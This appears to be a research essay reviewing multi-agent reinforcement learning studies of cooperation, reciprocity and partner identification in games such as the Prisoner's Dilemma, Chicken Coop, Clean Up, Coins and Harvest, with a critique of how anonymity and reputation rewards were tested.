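An agent with no memory and no label for its partner must treat every partner the same way. Its best policy is to always defect, which earns 4 from a tit-for-tat player (all of it in the first round) and 0 from a defector, an average of 2. Always cooperating would earn 20 from the tit-for-tat player and lose 20 to the defector, an average of 0.

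An agent that remembers the last move can cooperate in the first round and then copy its partner. It earns 20 with a tit-for-tat player and loses 2 to a defector, an average of 9 across the two partners. An agent that plays the same move all game, but sees a label for its partner's type from the start, can cooperate with the tit-for-tat player and defect against the defector. It earns 20 or 0, an average of 10. Memory adds 7 points a game, and the label adds 1 more because the agent avoids the first-round loss to defectors.

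These values depend heavily on the mixture of partners:

| Share of partners playing tit-for-tat | Best policy with no memory or label | Cooperate once, then copy | Know the type from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| One in nine | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Half | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| All | 20 | 20 | 20 |

(The figures leave out one trick. An agent that counted the rounds could earn 2 more from a tit-for-tat player by defecting in the tenth.)

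An agent that seeks only its own reward has a reason to tell partners apart only if they differ and some of them already reciprocate. If every partner defects, labels are useless, and an agent that cooperates once to test its partner loses 2 for no benefit. Testing increases an agent's reward only when more than one in nine partners play tit-for-tat. If they all do, memory and labels are useless again, because the agent can cooperate with everybody.

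Selfish learners that train together tend not to encounter a wide variety of opponents. Baker points out that if they all converge on defection, as his own selfish agents did, they never meet the variety that would teach them to match a partner's behavior.

### Selfish learners that reach reciprocity

Agents that seek only their own reward can still learn to cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each of which repeatedly adjusted its strategy in whichever direction most improved its own average payoff against all the others. When all of them learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.39, they settled on generous tit-for-tat. This strategy almost always cooperates after the partner cooperates and, when the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost, also cooperates after about half of the partner's defections.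 The population then earned nearly the maximum possible payoff.

In both cases, the learners quickly stopped forgiving defections. The outcome then depended on how many of them still returned cooperation. When learning speeds varied, the slow learners kept much of the reciprocity they happened to start with, which made it profitable for others to cooperate. When all learned at the same speed, too little reciprocity survived to make cooperation profitable.

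This is a counterexample to the idea that selfish learning must end in defection. But the simulation started with strategies spread evenly over the whole range, so about one learner in eight already had a degree of reciprocity above 1/2. Untrained neural networks hardly respond to their partner's moves, so they would not start this way. The simulated learners also knew exactly which change would improve their payoff, whereas a deep reinforcement learner has to estimate this from noisy experience. They responded to a partner's last move but could not tell who the partner was.

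### Pecking orders

Selfish agents do learn to use identity in a game where it tells them which move is better. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed this with a game called Chicken Coop. Six agents form random pairs, and the two members of each pair play one round of Chicken, choosing either "hawk" (press on) or "dove" (give way). The agent's payoff is:

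| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

An agent sees only its opponent's number, from 0 to 5. It has no record of past rounds, and its only reward is these payoffs. An episode ends after one round, so the agent has to store anything it learns about a particular opponent in the weights of its network, which it shares with no other agent.

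The experimenters trained 300 separate populations. In the populations they examined closely, every pair settled into a stable relationship, with one agent nearly always playing hawk and the other nearly always giving way. Across all 300, these relationships formed 248 distinct dominance hierarchies. Chance seems to have determined which agents became dominant. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and drawing one of these rankings at random for each population would produce about 245 different ones.

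Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, such as agent 1 dominating agent 2, agent 2 dominating agent 4 and agent 4 dominating agent 1. Far more would be expected to contain one if each pair had settled its relationship independently, since only about 2 per cent of all possible hierarchies for six agents are free of cycles. An agent's experience with one opponent must therefore have affected how it treated others. Perhaps an agent that did well by pressing on against one opponent became bolder with the rest because it used the same weights with all of them.

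To test whether recognition mattered, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. The more often they did this, the smaller the difference in aggression between the two members of a pair. That difference alone does not prove recognition, because a habitual hawk and a habitual dove would also differ in aggression even if neither recognised its opponent. Agents in the middle of a hierarchy provide better evidence. The third-ranked agent plays dove against two particular opponents and hawk against the other three, which it could not do without telling them apart.

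A hierarchy could persist after most of its members were replaced. When the experimenters put two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones, the newcomers' relationships with one another matched those of the agents they had replaced in a median of 80 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The two trained agents identified each newcomer only by its number, and treated it as they had treated the previous holder of that number. That treatment evidently affected how the newcomers behaved towards one another.

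Deference is easier to learn than cooperation because each step towards it immediately increases the agent's own reward. Against an opponent that is sure to play hawk, giving way loses 2 instead of 10. Against one that is sure to give way, playing hawk gains 5 instead of 0. Giving way becomes the better move once the opponent plays hawk more than 5 times in 13, or about 38 per cent of the time. Suppose agent 2 plays hawk against agent 5 a little more often than that, and agent 5 plays hawk a little less often. Agent 5 does better by giving way more, which gives agent 2 more reason to play hawk, and this in turn gives agent 5 more reason to give way. A small accidental difference grows into a fixed relationship, and each agent can then reliably choose the better move from its opponent's number.

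In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agent that starts to cooperate loses 2 in that round and recovers the loss only if its partner already responds to what it does. Deferring to agent 2 increases the weaker agent's reward even if agent 2 never reciprocates, but the weaker agent still receives −2 in every round they play. Both would have received 0 if they had given way to each other.

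## Does cooperation in Clean Up depend on players being able to tell each other apart?

Both people and artificial agents clean more in Clean Up when they can see who is who and how much each player has contributed. Only one experiment has tested this with both people and agents. Its agents had an extra reward that depended on the same information, so the result doesn't show that the agents cooperated more because they recognised one another.

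*Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the experiment. It is another version of the 2021 paper mentioned earlier. Hughes and colleagues published the same statistics again in 2025 with a revised interpretation, so the two publications count as one body of evidence.

### The human players

The researchers put 120 people into 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven with players identifiable and seven with players anonymous. Half the groups started with the identifiable condition and half with the anonymous one, so practice could not favour either. Players earned half a penny per point on top of a base payment of £15.

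In the identifiable condition, players had distinct colours and saw all five contribution bars. In the anonymous condition, they did not have distinct colours and saw only their own bar. The instructions also explained what the other players could see about them.

In a questionnaire afterwards, 113 of the 120 participants said they had paid attention to the five bars, but only 39 said the same of the single bar. They also rated how concerned they had been about what others thought of their cleaning, averaging 4.03 on a seven-point scale for the identifiable condition and 1.82 for the anonymous one.

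The game was a real dilemma for these players. Within a group, a person who cleaned for one step more than the group's average collected about one apple fewer than average. But when a group's average cleaning was one step higher, its members collected about 3.7 more apples each.

It was a milder dilemma than the Prisoner's Dilemma, though. McKee and colleagues counted a player as a cooperator if they cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode, and compared how many apples cooperators and free riders collected:

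| The other four players | Apples for a cooperator | Apples for a free rider |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 372 | 466 |
| All free-ride | 150 | 110 |

A player did better by free-riding if the others cooperated, but by cleaning if the others were free-riding too. People therefore had a selfish reason to do some cleaning even if nobody could identify them.

### The reputation reward

The researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition, then divided each population into 24 groups of five for testing.

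The agents in both conditions had an intrinsic reward based on the contribution scores described earlier, which rise by 1 whenever a player cleans and shrink by 3 per cent at every step. An agent's total reward at each step was

r = rₑ + rᵢ

where rₑ is the game's own reward, mostly from apples, and rᵢ is the reputation reward:

rᵢ = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own score and c̄ is the group's average. The first term penalizes the agent for scoring below the average, and the second for scoring above it. The researchers drew each agent's α at random between 2.4 and 3.0, and its β between 0.16 and 0.20. Across the population, α averaged about 2.71 and β about 0.18.

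If the group's average is 20, an agent with a score of 10 loses 2.71 × 10 = 27.1 points at that step, while an agent with a score of 30 loses 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 points. An agent with a score of 20 loses nothing. The penalty for being below the average is about 15 times as large as the penalty for being equally far above it.

These penalties are large compared with an apple, which is worth 1 point, and they recur at every step until the gap closes. It takes only about 12 steps of continuous cleaning to raise a score from 0 to 10.

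The formula also gives the value of a single step of cleaning. Suppose an agent's score is well below the average, which includes its own score. Cleaning once raises its score by 1 and the average by 0.2, so the gap narrows by 0.8. This saves the agent about 2.2 points immediately, and the saving then shrinks by 3 per cent a step, as the scores do. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, the total saving is about 55 points, equivalent to 55 apples.

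Hughes and colleagues relate this reward to competitive altruism, the theory that people compete to appear more generous than their peers because a good reputation benefits them later. The formula only partly fits that theory, because an agent does best when it matches the average and loses a little by appearing more generous than the rest.

### How much difference identifiability made

Both human and agent groups cleaned more and earned more in the identifiable condition. The table gives the averages per episode for a whole group, with the F ratio for each difference. The F ratio compares the variation that the condition explains with the variation it doesn't.

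| | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | F | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 1090.7 | 337 | 396 | 199.4 |
| Points earned | 339 | 604 | 2030.3 | 982 | 1,227 | 89.4 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.56 | 0.75 | 758.3 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 29.4 |
| Territoriality score | 0.58 | 0.42 | 432.0 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 138.4 |

All eight differences are significant (p < 0.0001). Identifiable agents cleaned 41 per cent more than anonymous ones and earned 78 per cent more points. For people, the increases were 18 and 25 per cent. The totals for people and agents aren't directly comparable, because the human episodes were twice as long and apples grew back more easily in them.

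Anonymity reduced cooperation in Clean Up but did not eliminate it, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that anonymity "destroys cooperation". Anonymous human groups did 85 per cent as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80 per cent as many points. Anonymous agents did 71 per cent as much cleaning as identifiable agents, but earned only 56 per cent as many points.

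The very large F ratios for agents also need some care, because they come from many test episodes but only one trained population per condition. The 120 agents in a population learned by playing with one another, so they could all have developed similar habits partly by chance. More test episodes would measure those habits more precisely but would not show how a second population would behave. The human result is better supported in this respect, since 24 separate groups each played in both conditions.

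### Taking turns

The researchers also asked how the groups divided the work. Players could take turns cleaning the river, or each could clean a separate stretch.

To measure turn-taking, McKee and colleagues listed the order in which players entered the river to clean. They scored this order from 0, if one player took every turn, to 1, if four other turns always passed before the same player returned. Groups with identifiable players scored higher than groups with anonymous players, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that both people and agents solved the problem by taking turns.

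The evidence that players take turns when they can tell each other apart is much better for agents than for people. If five players entered the river in a random order, with each equally likely to go next, the turn-taking score would average about 0.59. Identifiable agents scored 0.75, so they rotated. Human groups scored 0.58 when anonymous and 0.62 when identifiable, so they were close to a random order in both conditions. The small rise might only mean that identifiable groups shared the cleaning more equally, because random turns produce a lower score when one or two players do most of the work.

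The territoriality score measures how little the players' routes through the river overlap. With five players, it is in practice 1 divided by the average number of players who visited each cell. When agents became identifiable, their score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, which means the average rose from roughly 1.7 to 2.4 visitors per cell. Groups evidently did not respond by dividing the river into territories. But players who spend more time cleaning are also likely to cover more of the river, so the extra cleaning may explain some of the extra overlap.

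Turn-taking statistically accounted for 124 of the 265 extra points that identifiable agents earned, and for 71 of the 245 extra points that people earned. This correlation doesn't establish that turn-taking caused the higher returns.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than keeping to separate stretches of river. A player in the orchard who sees a cleaner leave the river can expect apples to become scarce unless somebody else starts cleaning. But agents that begin by moving at random will almost never keep to five separate stretches by chance, so they don't get to discover that this works.

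The agents' behavior may have a more direct explanation. Scores fade quickly, so the agent that cleaned longest ago tends to have the lowest score and receive the largest penalty, which gives it the most to gain by cleaning next. This would produce something like a rotation even if every agent ignored who had just left the river.

### What anonymity changed for the agents

For people, anonymity changed only what they could see. For agents, it also changed the reward.

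The two publications describe the agents' anonymous condition differently. McKee and colleagues write that an identifiable agent received contribution information about everyone, while an anonymous agent received it only for players within nine cells, so cleaning farther away did not count towards the scores it received. Hughes and colleagues write instead that substantial noise corrupted the scores, and that even identifiable agents received information only about players in view.

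Either way, the agent calculated its reputation reward from the scores it received. In the nine-cell version, for example, an agent might be picking apples at one end of the map, with a score of almost 0 because it hasn't cleaned for a long time. Two of the other four players are in the river, out of range, with true scores of 10 and 15, and the other two have scores of 0.

In the identifiable condition, the group's average is 25 ÷ 5 = 5, and the agent loses 2.71 × 5 ≈ 13.6 points per step until it starts to catch up. In the anonymous condition, if none of that cleaning has registered, the average appears to be 0, so the agent loses nothing and can keep picking apples.

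The second agent has less reason to clean, whether or not it can recognise anyone. McKee and colleagues intended this effect, writing that identifiability "allows the intrinsic motivation for reputation to act", while anonymity weakens its influence. The experiment shows that a reputation reward produces more cleaning when it rests on full information. But it would have given the same result if the agents had ignored which co-player was which.

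The reward also doesn't require an agent to know who did what. If the companions with scores of 10 and 15 swapped scores, the average would still be 5 and the agent would receive the same penalty, because the group's average is enough to calculate it. The reward does make cooperation conditional on the behaviour of the group as a whole, since an agent has more reason to clean when the others have been cleaning. But it gives the agent no reason to favour a companion who cleans over one who doesn't.

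Agents may still have used the separate scores in another way, such as following one reliable cleaner to the river or fining the player with the lowest score. Neither publication reports whether an agent's cleaning or fining depended on a particular co-player's record, so these results can't show whether any agent did this.

Agents can also coordinate in Clean Up without being able to tell each other apart. The documentation page *clean up*, for a version of the game from the Melting Pot suite, describes an input that gives each player the number of others who cleaned at the current step, without identifying them. Productive players can use this number to avoid all cleaning at once when there are already plenty of apples.

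### The missing control

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of an identity signal because every agent also had the reputation reward. A control would train identifiable and anonymous agents without that reward, by setting α and β to 0. If the identifiable agents cleaned no more than the anonymous ones, the signal alone would have no effect. Neither McKee and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues report such a control.

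Selfish agents would probably have ignored the signal. Hughes and colleagues note that most learning algorithms don't cooperate in Clean Up, and the selfish agents in *SocialJax* earned nothing in it. But those agents probably had no recurrent memory, and they played with different settings, so they can't serve as a control.

A different control would separate the effect of the reward from that of the information. The environment could calculate the reputation reward from everyone's true scores but show each agent only the degraded ones. If these agents still cleaned as much as identifiable agents, the accurate reward would explain the result, and the agents' knowledge of their companions would hardly matter. If they cleaned less, the information would matter too, perhaps because an agent needs to see that it is falling behind in order to respond.

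To test whether agents recognise individuals, which neither of these controls would do, an experimenter could shuffle the four companions' scores at every step. The scores would still give an agent the group's average, and so the same reputation reward, but the agent could no longer match each score to a player. Any drop in cooperation would show that the agents had been using the link between a player and its record.

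### Is the reward too small to matter?

Hughes and colleagues argue that the reputation reward works by steering exploration. It leads the population to try behaviour it would otherwise have missed, and so to discover that cleaning is worthwhile. They are answering the objection that agents clean simply because the model rewards them for it. They say that the reputation reward is never positive and that, once training has converged, it is always small compared with the reward from the game. In their view, trained agents therefore get little of their reward from cleaning.

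The account of exploration is plausible. If nobody cleans, all the scores are 0 and nobody is penalized, so the reward doesn't push a group of free riders to start cleaning. But agents act more or less at random at the start of training, and some will clean by accident. The others then fall below the average and start losing points, which gives them a reason to clean too.

The claim that the reward stops mattering later is harder to accept, because a penalty can be effective even if it is rarely incurred. If a heavy fine keeps drivers to the speed limit, they will pay little in fines, but they might well speed up if the fine were abolished. Similarly, a small reputation penalty at the end of training might mean only that agents have learned to avoid it.

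The averages in the table show roughly how much an agent would lose if it stopped cleaning. Each identifiable agent cleaned for about 84 of 1,000 steps, which corresponds to an average score of about 2.8. If one agent stopped while the other four continued, the group's average would fall to about 2.25, and that agent would lose about 6 points per step. The game gave each agent only about 0.12 points per step, so at the end of training an agent still had far more to lose from a poor reputation than from a shortage of apples.

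The evidence that the penalties are small is also weak. The researchers used a statistical test to show that agents received significantly less reputation reward than reward from the game. But the reputation reward is never positive, so agents with positive scores would pass this test however large their penalties were. For example, a loss of 1,000 points is less than a gain of 100. The test would need to compare the absolute sizes of the two rewards.

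The published figures suggest that the penalties could have been larger than the reward from apples. If the five agents took turns as evenly as possible, each cleaning for one step before the next took over, their scores would still differ slightly at any moment because some had cleaned more recently than others. With 422 cleaning steps per episode, the formula gives an average penalty of about 0.35 points per step, roughly three times the reward from apples. Longer turns would widen the gaps between scores and increase the penalties.

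This estimate assumes that the reward covered all five players, as McKee and colleagues describe, and that the training code did not rescale it. The penalties would have been smaller if agents considered only the players in view, or if they sometimes cleaned at the same time. Even so, the published formula is hard to reconcile with a negligible reward.

### Who decides what counts as a contribution?

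Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that their agents share common knowledge of a norm that players should spend time cleaning the river. The designers built this norm into the contribution scores, so an agent doesn't have to work out that cleaning is the behaviour that matters or persuade others that it is.

Reputation in this model is therefore a measured score, whereas reputation in ordinary life depends on what other people think. Agents don't judge one another, and they don't have to treat a well-regarded companion any better. An agent automatically receives a penalty for a low score, even if its companions never react to it.

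The researchers suggest that future agents might develop the norm themselves. They cite Vinitsky and colleagues (2023), whose agents tend to punish whatever behaviour the others already punish. This tendency can produce arbitrary or harmful norms as easily as useful ones. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose adding competition between groups, so that groups whose norms lower everyone's returns would die out.

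They claim only that their model reproduces the difference between the two conditions, not that a concern for reputation necessarily explains why the human groups cooperated. They add that anonymity probably wouldn't affect other cooperative agents, because the mechanisms behind their cooperation don't depend on identifying individuals.

### Visible contributions and recognised individuals

The human half of the experiment avoids the problem with the reward, but colours and bars were either both present or both absent. People may therefore have cleaned more because they recognised individuals, because contributions were visible, or because of the combination.

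Economists have separated these two factors in a simpler game, in which each member of a group decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a shared fund that benefits everyone. Andreoni and Petrie (2004), in *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, had people play this in groups of five, with and without photographs of the group's members, and with and without a list of what each had given. In all four versions, players knew the group's total. On average they gave the following shares of their tokens:

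| | No photographs | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributions hidden | 30.3% | 39.5% |
| Individual contributions shown | 26.9% | 48.1% |

Without photographs, the list of contributions ran from largest to smallest, so nobody could tell who had given which amount. Neither this list nor photographs alone made a significant difference to giving. Showing photographs and contributions together, which let people connect each contribution to the person who made it, raised giving by 59 per cent.

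A photograph reveals much more than a player's colour in Clean Up, because players might recognise each other outside the laboratory. The economist Guo (2023, *Doing Good in the Digital World*) tested whether a less revealing label would be enough. Players in fixed groups of four were identified by a photograph, a cartoon avatar they had designed, or a random three-digit number. After each of 32 rounds, they saw everyone's contributions either next to these labels or ranked from largest to smallest in a list separate from the labels. A comparison group had no labels and saw only the total.

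When contributions appeared next to the labels, people gave just as much whether the label was a number or a photograph. Players gave all their tokens 62.3 per cent of the time when they could match each contribution to a label, compared with 38.6 per cent when they saw contributions in a separate list and 16.6 per cent in the comparison group.

These results make it more likely that the colours in Clean Up contributed to the human result. A colour that stays with a player throughout an episode works much like one of Guo's numbers, and the bars next to it show what that player has done. But seeing contributions had some effect in Guo's experiment even when players could not match them to labels, so the bars in Clean Up may account for part of the difference by themselves. An experiment with coloured avatars and no bars, or with bars in a neutral colour, would help separate the effect of the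 colours from that of the bars.

Linking players to their records can increase cooperation in more than one way, including through conditional cooperation. Guo found that players gave less after another member of their group had given nothing, but only when they could see individual contributions, and that this response was stronger when they could match contributions to labels. However, the shared fund benefited everyone, so players who gave less also hurt generous players, as in Clean Up.

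The other possibility is that people clean because they care how they look to others. The questionnaire in the Clean Up experiment supports this, since players reported more concern about others' opinions of their cleaning when they were identifiable. A person who cleans for this reason needs to believe that others can recognise them, but doesn't need to recognise others or remember what they have done.

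## If agents are rewarded for reciprocating, do they need to know who is who?

The reputation reward in Clean Up gave agents a reason to clean, but no reason to favour co-players who clean over those who don't. Other researchers have built reciprocity into their agents, so that an agent's behaviour depends on what a particular co-player has done. Such an agent has to link behaviour to the right co-player, but in most of these experiments either there is only one co-player or the designer makes the link.

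### Switching between two policies

Tit-for-tat copies a move labelled "cooperate" or "defect", but a gridworld has no such moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich solved this by training two complete policies. They trained a pair of agents to maximise the sum of both players' rewards for the cooperative policy, and each agent to maximise only its own reward for the defecting policy. Their reciprocating agent, which served as the "teacher" for a selfish learner in Coins, has both policies and switches between them during a game.

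The agent starts by cooperating. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates how much the partner gained by departing from cooperative play:

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*)

Here s is the state of the game, a is the partner's move, and a* is the move the cooperative policy would have made. Q is the total reward the partner can expect after a move if both players cooperate from then on. To estimate the difference, the agent simulates one batch of games starting with the partner's actual move and another starting with the cooperative move, then compares the partner's average reward in the two.

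When the partner's total gain passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for long enough to reduce the partner's payoff by more than a chosen multiple of that total. The agent then resets the total to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime, whereas a tit-for-tat agent would wait for the partner to cooperate first.

The results from Coins suggest how long a punishment has to last. Players move on a five-by-five board for about 500 steps. Two cooperators earn 68 points each, but two players who take every coin earn only 2 each, because each loses 2 points whenever the other takes one of its coins, which cancels nearly all its gains. Each step of mutual defection therefore leaves a player about 0.13 points worse off than mutual cooperation would. If the partner gains 1 point by taking the agent's coin, the agent must defect for about 8 steps to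 cancel that gain, or 16 to make the partner lose twice what it gained.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a stricter agent, Grim, which defects for the rest of the game as soon as its partner makes any move that the cooperative policy would not have made. The table shows each strategy's average score in Coins:

| Strategy | With a copy of itself | Against a steady defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 |
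| Always defect | 2 | 2 |
| Grim | 2 | 2 |
| Switching agent | 63 | −14 |

Grim does no better with a copy of itself than a defector does. It treats an unexpected route to a coin as a defection, even though there may be several equally good routes. The switching agent ignores such differences because they don't change the partner's expected reward. The switching agent still loses some reward to a steady defector, which can exploit it each time it returns to cooperation.

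The switching agent stores only two numbers about its partner: the running total and the number of punishment steps left. It doesn't need to identify the partner because there is only one. In a group, it would need a separate total for each co-player and a way to punish one without hurting the rest.

### Rewarding an agent for matching another

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended reciprocity to groups of five. They point out that a single cooperative policy is hard to define in a game like Clean Up, where the best outcome requires some players to clean while others eat. Their agents therefore learn to match another player's level of cooperation instead of switching between two extremes.

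They used two kinds of learning agent. An innovator is a selfish learner. An imitator receives the game's reward plus an intrinsic reward for being as "nice" as the innovator:

r = −(N_im − N_inv)²

N_im and N_inv measure how nice the imitator and the innovator have recently been. If the innovator scores 5, an imitator that scores 4 loses 1 point, and one that scores 2 or 8 loses 9, so being too generous is penalized as much as being too mean. The researchers scaled this penalty relative to its average in each batch of experience, so the pressure to match doesn't weaken as the imitators improve.

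One of the two measures of niceness is hand-coded, so the designers decide which actions count. In Clean Up, an agent's score rises by 1 when it removes pollution and shrinks by 5 per cent at every step. An act of cleaning therefore loses half its weight in about 14 steps and nine-tenths in 45, so an imitator has little reason to respond to anything older.

In the learned version, a "niceness network" estimates how each of the innovator's actions changes what the imitator can expect to earn. The niceness of an action a in state s is

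n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the imitator's expected return given the innovator's current state, and Q(s, a) is the imitator's expected return once the innovator has chosen action a. If the imitator expects 10 points and the innovator's move lowers this to 9, the move has a niceness of −1. N is the sum of these niceness values, again with a decay of 5 per cent a step.

The network learns from the innovator's states and actions, paired with the rewards the imitator later receives. It adjusts each estimate towards the rewards that followed and its own later estimates, a method called temporal-difference learning. To calculate N_im, the imitator applies the same network to its own actions, as if it were the innovator. This works only if both agents have the same actions, see the game the same way and earn rewards by the same rules. In Coins, where the players own different colours, the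 researchers swapped the colours in the innovator's view.

This definition measures niceness relative to the innovator's habits, because V is the average of Q over the moves the innovator tends to make. An innovator that cleaned in a completely predictable way would score 0 for every move, however much it cleaned, and so would an imitator that followed the same routine. But if the imitator did something the innovator never does, the network would have no relevant data for scoring it. Eccles and colleagues therefore added a separate penalty for moves the innovator would be unlikely to make.

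### Coins, Clean Up and Harvest

In Coins, both versions of the imitator earned more in total with an innovator than two selfish agents earned together, and the innovator learned to take fewer of its partner's coins. The network had learned roughly which actions were harmful. In 100 games after training, its average niceness score was −0.35 for taking the imitator's coin, and almost 0 for taking the innovator's own coin or no coin. The score of −0.35 is much smaller in size than the 2 points the coin's owner loses. The network also gave negative scores to moves towards the imitator's coin, so it had probably counted much of the loss before the innovator reached it.

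Neither version cooperated as well as Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent. Eccles and colleagues suggest that changing clearly from cooperation to defection teaches a selfish partner more effectively than adjusting gradually.

In Clean Up, each group had one innovator and four imitators. These groups cleaned and earned far more than groups of selfish agents, and the learned measure did nearly as well as the hand-coded one. In a typical episode, the innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it.

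An invented example shows why a selfish innovator would do this. Suppose a player gives up one apple each time it cleans, and each cleaning produces two apples, which the five players share equally. A player who cleans alone gets back 0.4 of an apple, a net loss of 0.6. If all four imitators also clean, the innovator gets two apples for the one it gave up. Two followers are enough to make cleaning worthwhile.

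In the third game, Harvest, players collect apples and cooperate by leaving some unpicked. How fast an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares of it. Hughes and colleagues (2018) give the chance of regrowth per step as 5 per cent with three or more apples nearby, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none. A player who takes the last apple in a patch gains 1 point and destroys the patch for the rest of the episode.

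Eccles and colleagues measured sustainability by the average time at which players collected apples, as a fraction of the episode's length. Perfectly even harvesting would score 0.5. Selfish agents scored only 0.1, which corresponds to an average of about step 100 in a 1,000-step episode. Groups with imitators also became less sustainable early in training, as they learned to collect apples faster, but then recovered. The hand-coded version, which scored each apple by how many other apples were nearby, recovered sooner and did better than the learned version.

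### Testing whether reciprocity was responsible

Eccles and colleagues then removed parts of the imitator's design in Clean Up. With only the penalty for unusual moves, the group did no better than selfish agents. When the imitator kept only the reward for matching niceness, the group sometimes cooperated, but the results varied more from run to run.

The innovator has a reason to clean only if the imitators respond to its behavior within the same episode. An imitator that has learned the innovator's habits over many episodes will behave in much the same way whether or not the innovator cleans in the current one.

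The researchers also took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators and trained several copies of it together. Cleaning and rewards soon fell. The innovator had cooperated because others followed it, and its copies returned to free-riding when that stopped. The same could happen to any selfish learner taught to cooperate by a reciprocating partner.

To measure who responded to whom, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict every player's moves from recordings of Clean Up. The strength of the network's internal connection from one player to another served as a measure of influence:

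| Measure of niceness | Innovator on imitator | Imitator on innovator | Imitator on imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Learned | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The figure for selfish agents playing together was 0.27. With the hand-coded measure, imitators clearly followed the innovator and affected one another no more than selfish agents did. The evidence for the learned measure is weaker because 0.35 is not far above 0.27. But 0.35 is still higher than the influence between other players in the same group.

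The imitators must have been able to pick out the innovator, but the table doesn't show how. They may have recognised it by its appearance. In the researchers' video the innovator is purple and the imitators are four other colours, though the paper doesn't specify whether the agents saw the same colours. Or they may have followed whichever player set out for the river first, which was usually the innovator, and so responded to its behaviour without recognising it as an individual.

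### Would anonymity matter to an imitator?

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2025 that anonymity should not affect these agents. They wrote that an imitator needs to know how much others clean, but "their identity has no effect". They made similar arguments about agents motivated by fairness or social influence, and about agents that make contracts, because none of these designs explicitly requires an agent to track individuals.

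However, the imitator's reward does depend on a particular individual, because the formula uses the innovator's niceness rather than that of whichever player is nearby. If the innovator scores 5 and all four imitators score 0, each imitator loses 25 points. An imitator would lose nothing if the formula mistakenly compared it with another imitator.

Imitators never make this mistake because the designers specify which player is the innovator and give the reward calculation access to that player's actions and, in the learned version, its states. Disguising the avatars would therefore leave the reward unchanged but make it harder for an imitator to see which player to match.

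For Hughes and colleagues' own anonymous agents, by contrast, noise affected the contribution scores used to calculate their reputation reward. Adding similar noise to the innovator's record would probably weaken cooperation among imitators too. The effect of anonymity on an agent therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter hides identities only from the agent's view or also from the calculation of its reward.

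Their argument still has some merit, because a fully anonymous version of the imitator might work. Suppose each imitator tried to match the average score of its four co-players instead of the innovator's score. If the innovator scores 5 and the others 0, that average is 1.25. Once all four imitators reach 1.25, the average rises to about 2.2, then to 2.9, and so on. They settle at the score m where m = (5 + 3m)/4, so m = 5. They end up matching the innovator without knowing which player it is, though more slowly.

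This works because every imitator follows someone else, so only the innovator sets its own level. With two innovators, one scoring 10 and the other 0, three anonymous imitators would settle at 5. They would treat the free rider the same as the cooperator. An anonymous agent can therefore cooperate more when its group does, but it cannot reserve its cooperation for the members who deserve it.

Hughes and colleagues present their claim as a belief and don't report testing it on any of these agents. Eccles and colleagues also didn't compare imitators that could identify the innovator with imitators that couldn't. The calculation above suggests that anonymity doesn't have to prevent cooperation, but an experiment could still find that anonymity slows learning or makes it less reliable.

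### Fairness, influence and contracts

The argument fits some of the other designs better than it fits imitators. In the fairness model that Hughes and colleagues published in 2018, an agent in a group of five receives

u = r − (α/4) × Σ max(e_j − e, 0) − (β/4) × Σ max(e − e_j, 0)

Here r is the agent's reward from the game, e is its recent reward, and e_j is co-player j's recent reward. The α term penalises the agent for earning less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the β term penalises it for earning more, which they compare to guilt. If two co-players swapped rewards, neither sum would change, so the penalty doesn't depend on which co-player earned which reward.

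In Clean Up, groups of five agents that were penalized for earning more than others ("guilt") cooperated, with two of the five consistently doing much of the cleaning. Guilt gives a high-earning agent a reason to clean no matter who benefits, so anonymity should matter little as long as the agent knows how much the others earn.

In Harvest, a single envious agent could make the group's harvesting sustainable by fining players who took too many apples. To fine the right player, it might have needed only to see who was overharvesting at that moment. Hughes and colleagues suggest that envious agents may also avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation. If so, they would need to know which players were likely to retaliate, and anonymity could matter.

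In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for affecting what others do. The more an agent's action changes a co-player's likely next move, compared with the average over other actions the agent could have taken, the larger its reward. The agent adds up these rewards over all its co-players. In Clean Up, one agent trained this way moved only when it was going after an apple, so others could infer from its movements that there were apples they couldn't see.

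The total influence reward doesn't depend on which co-player the agent influenced. But in the version where agents calculated their own rewards, each agent had a model that predicted the next move of every other agent from their previous moves, so the design already separated the co-players' actions. Identity may matter more when agents send messages. Jaques and colleagues argue that a sender gains nothing from unreliable messages because it would lose influence over the listener over time. In a group, that requires the listener to know who sent which message. Their agents received all the messages in one combined list, so they could tell senders apart if each sender kept the same place in it.

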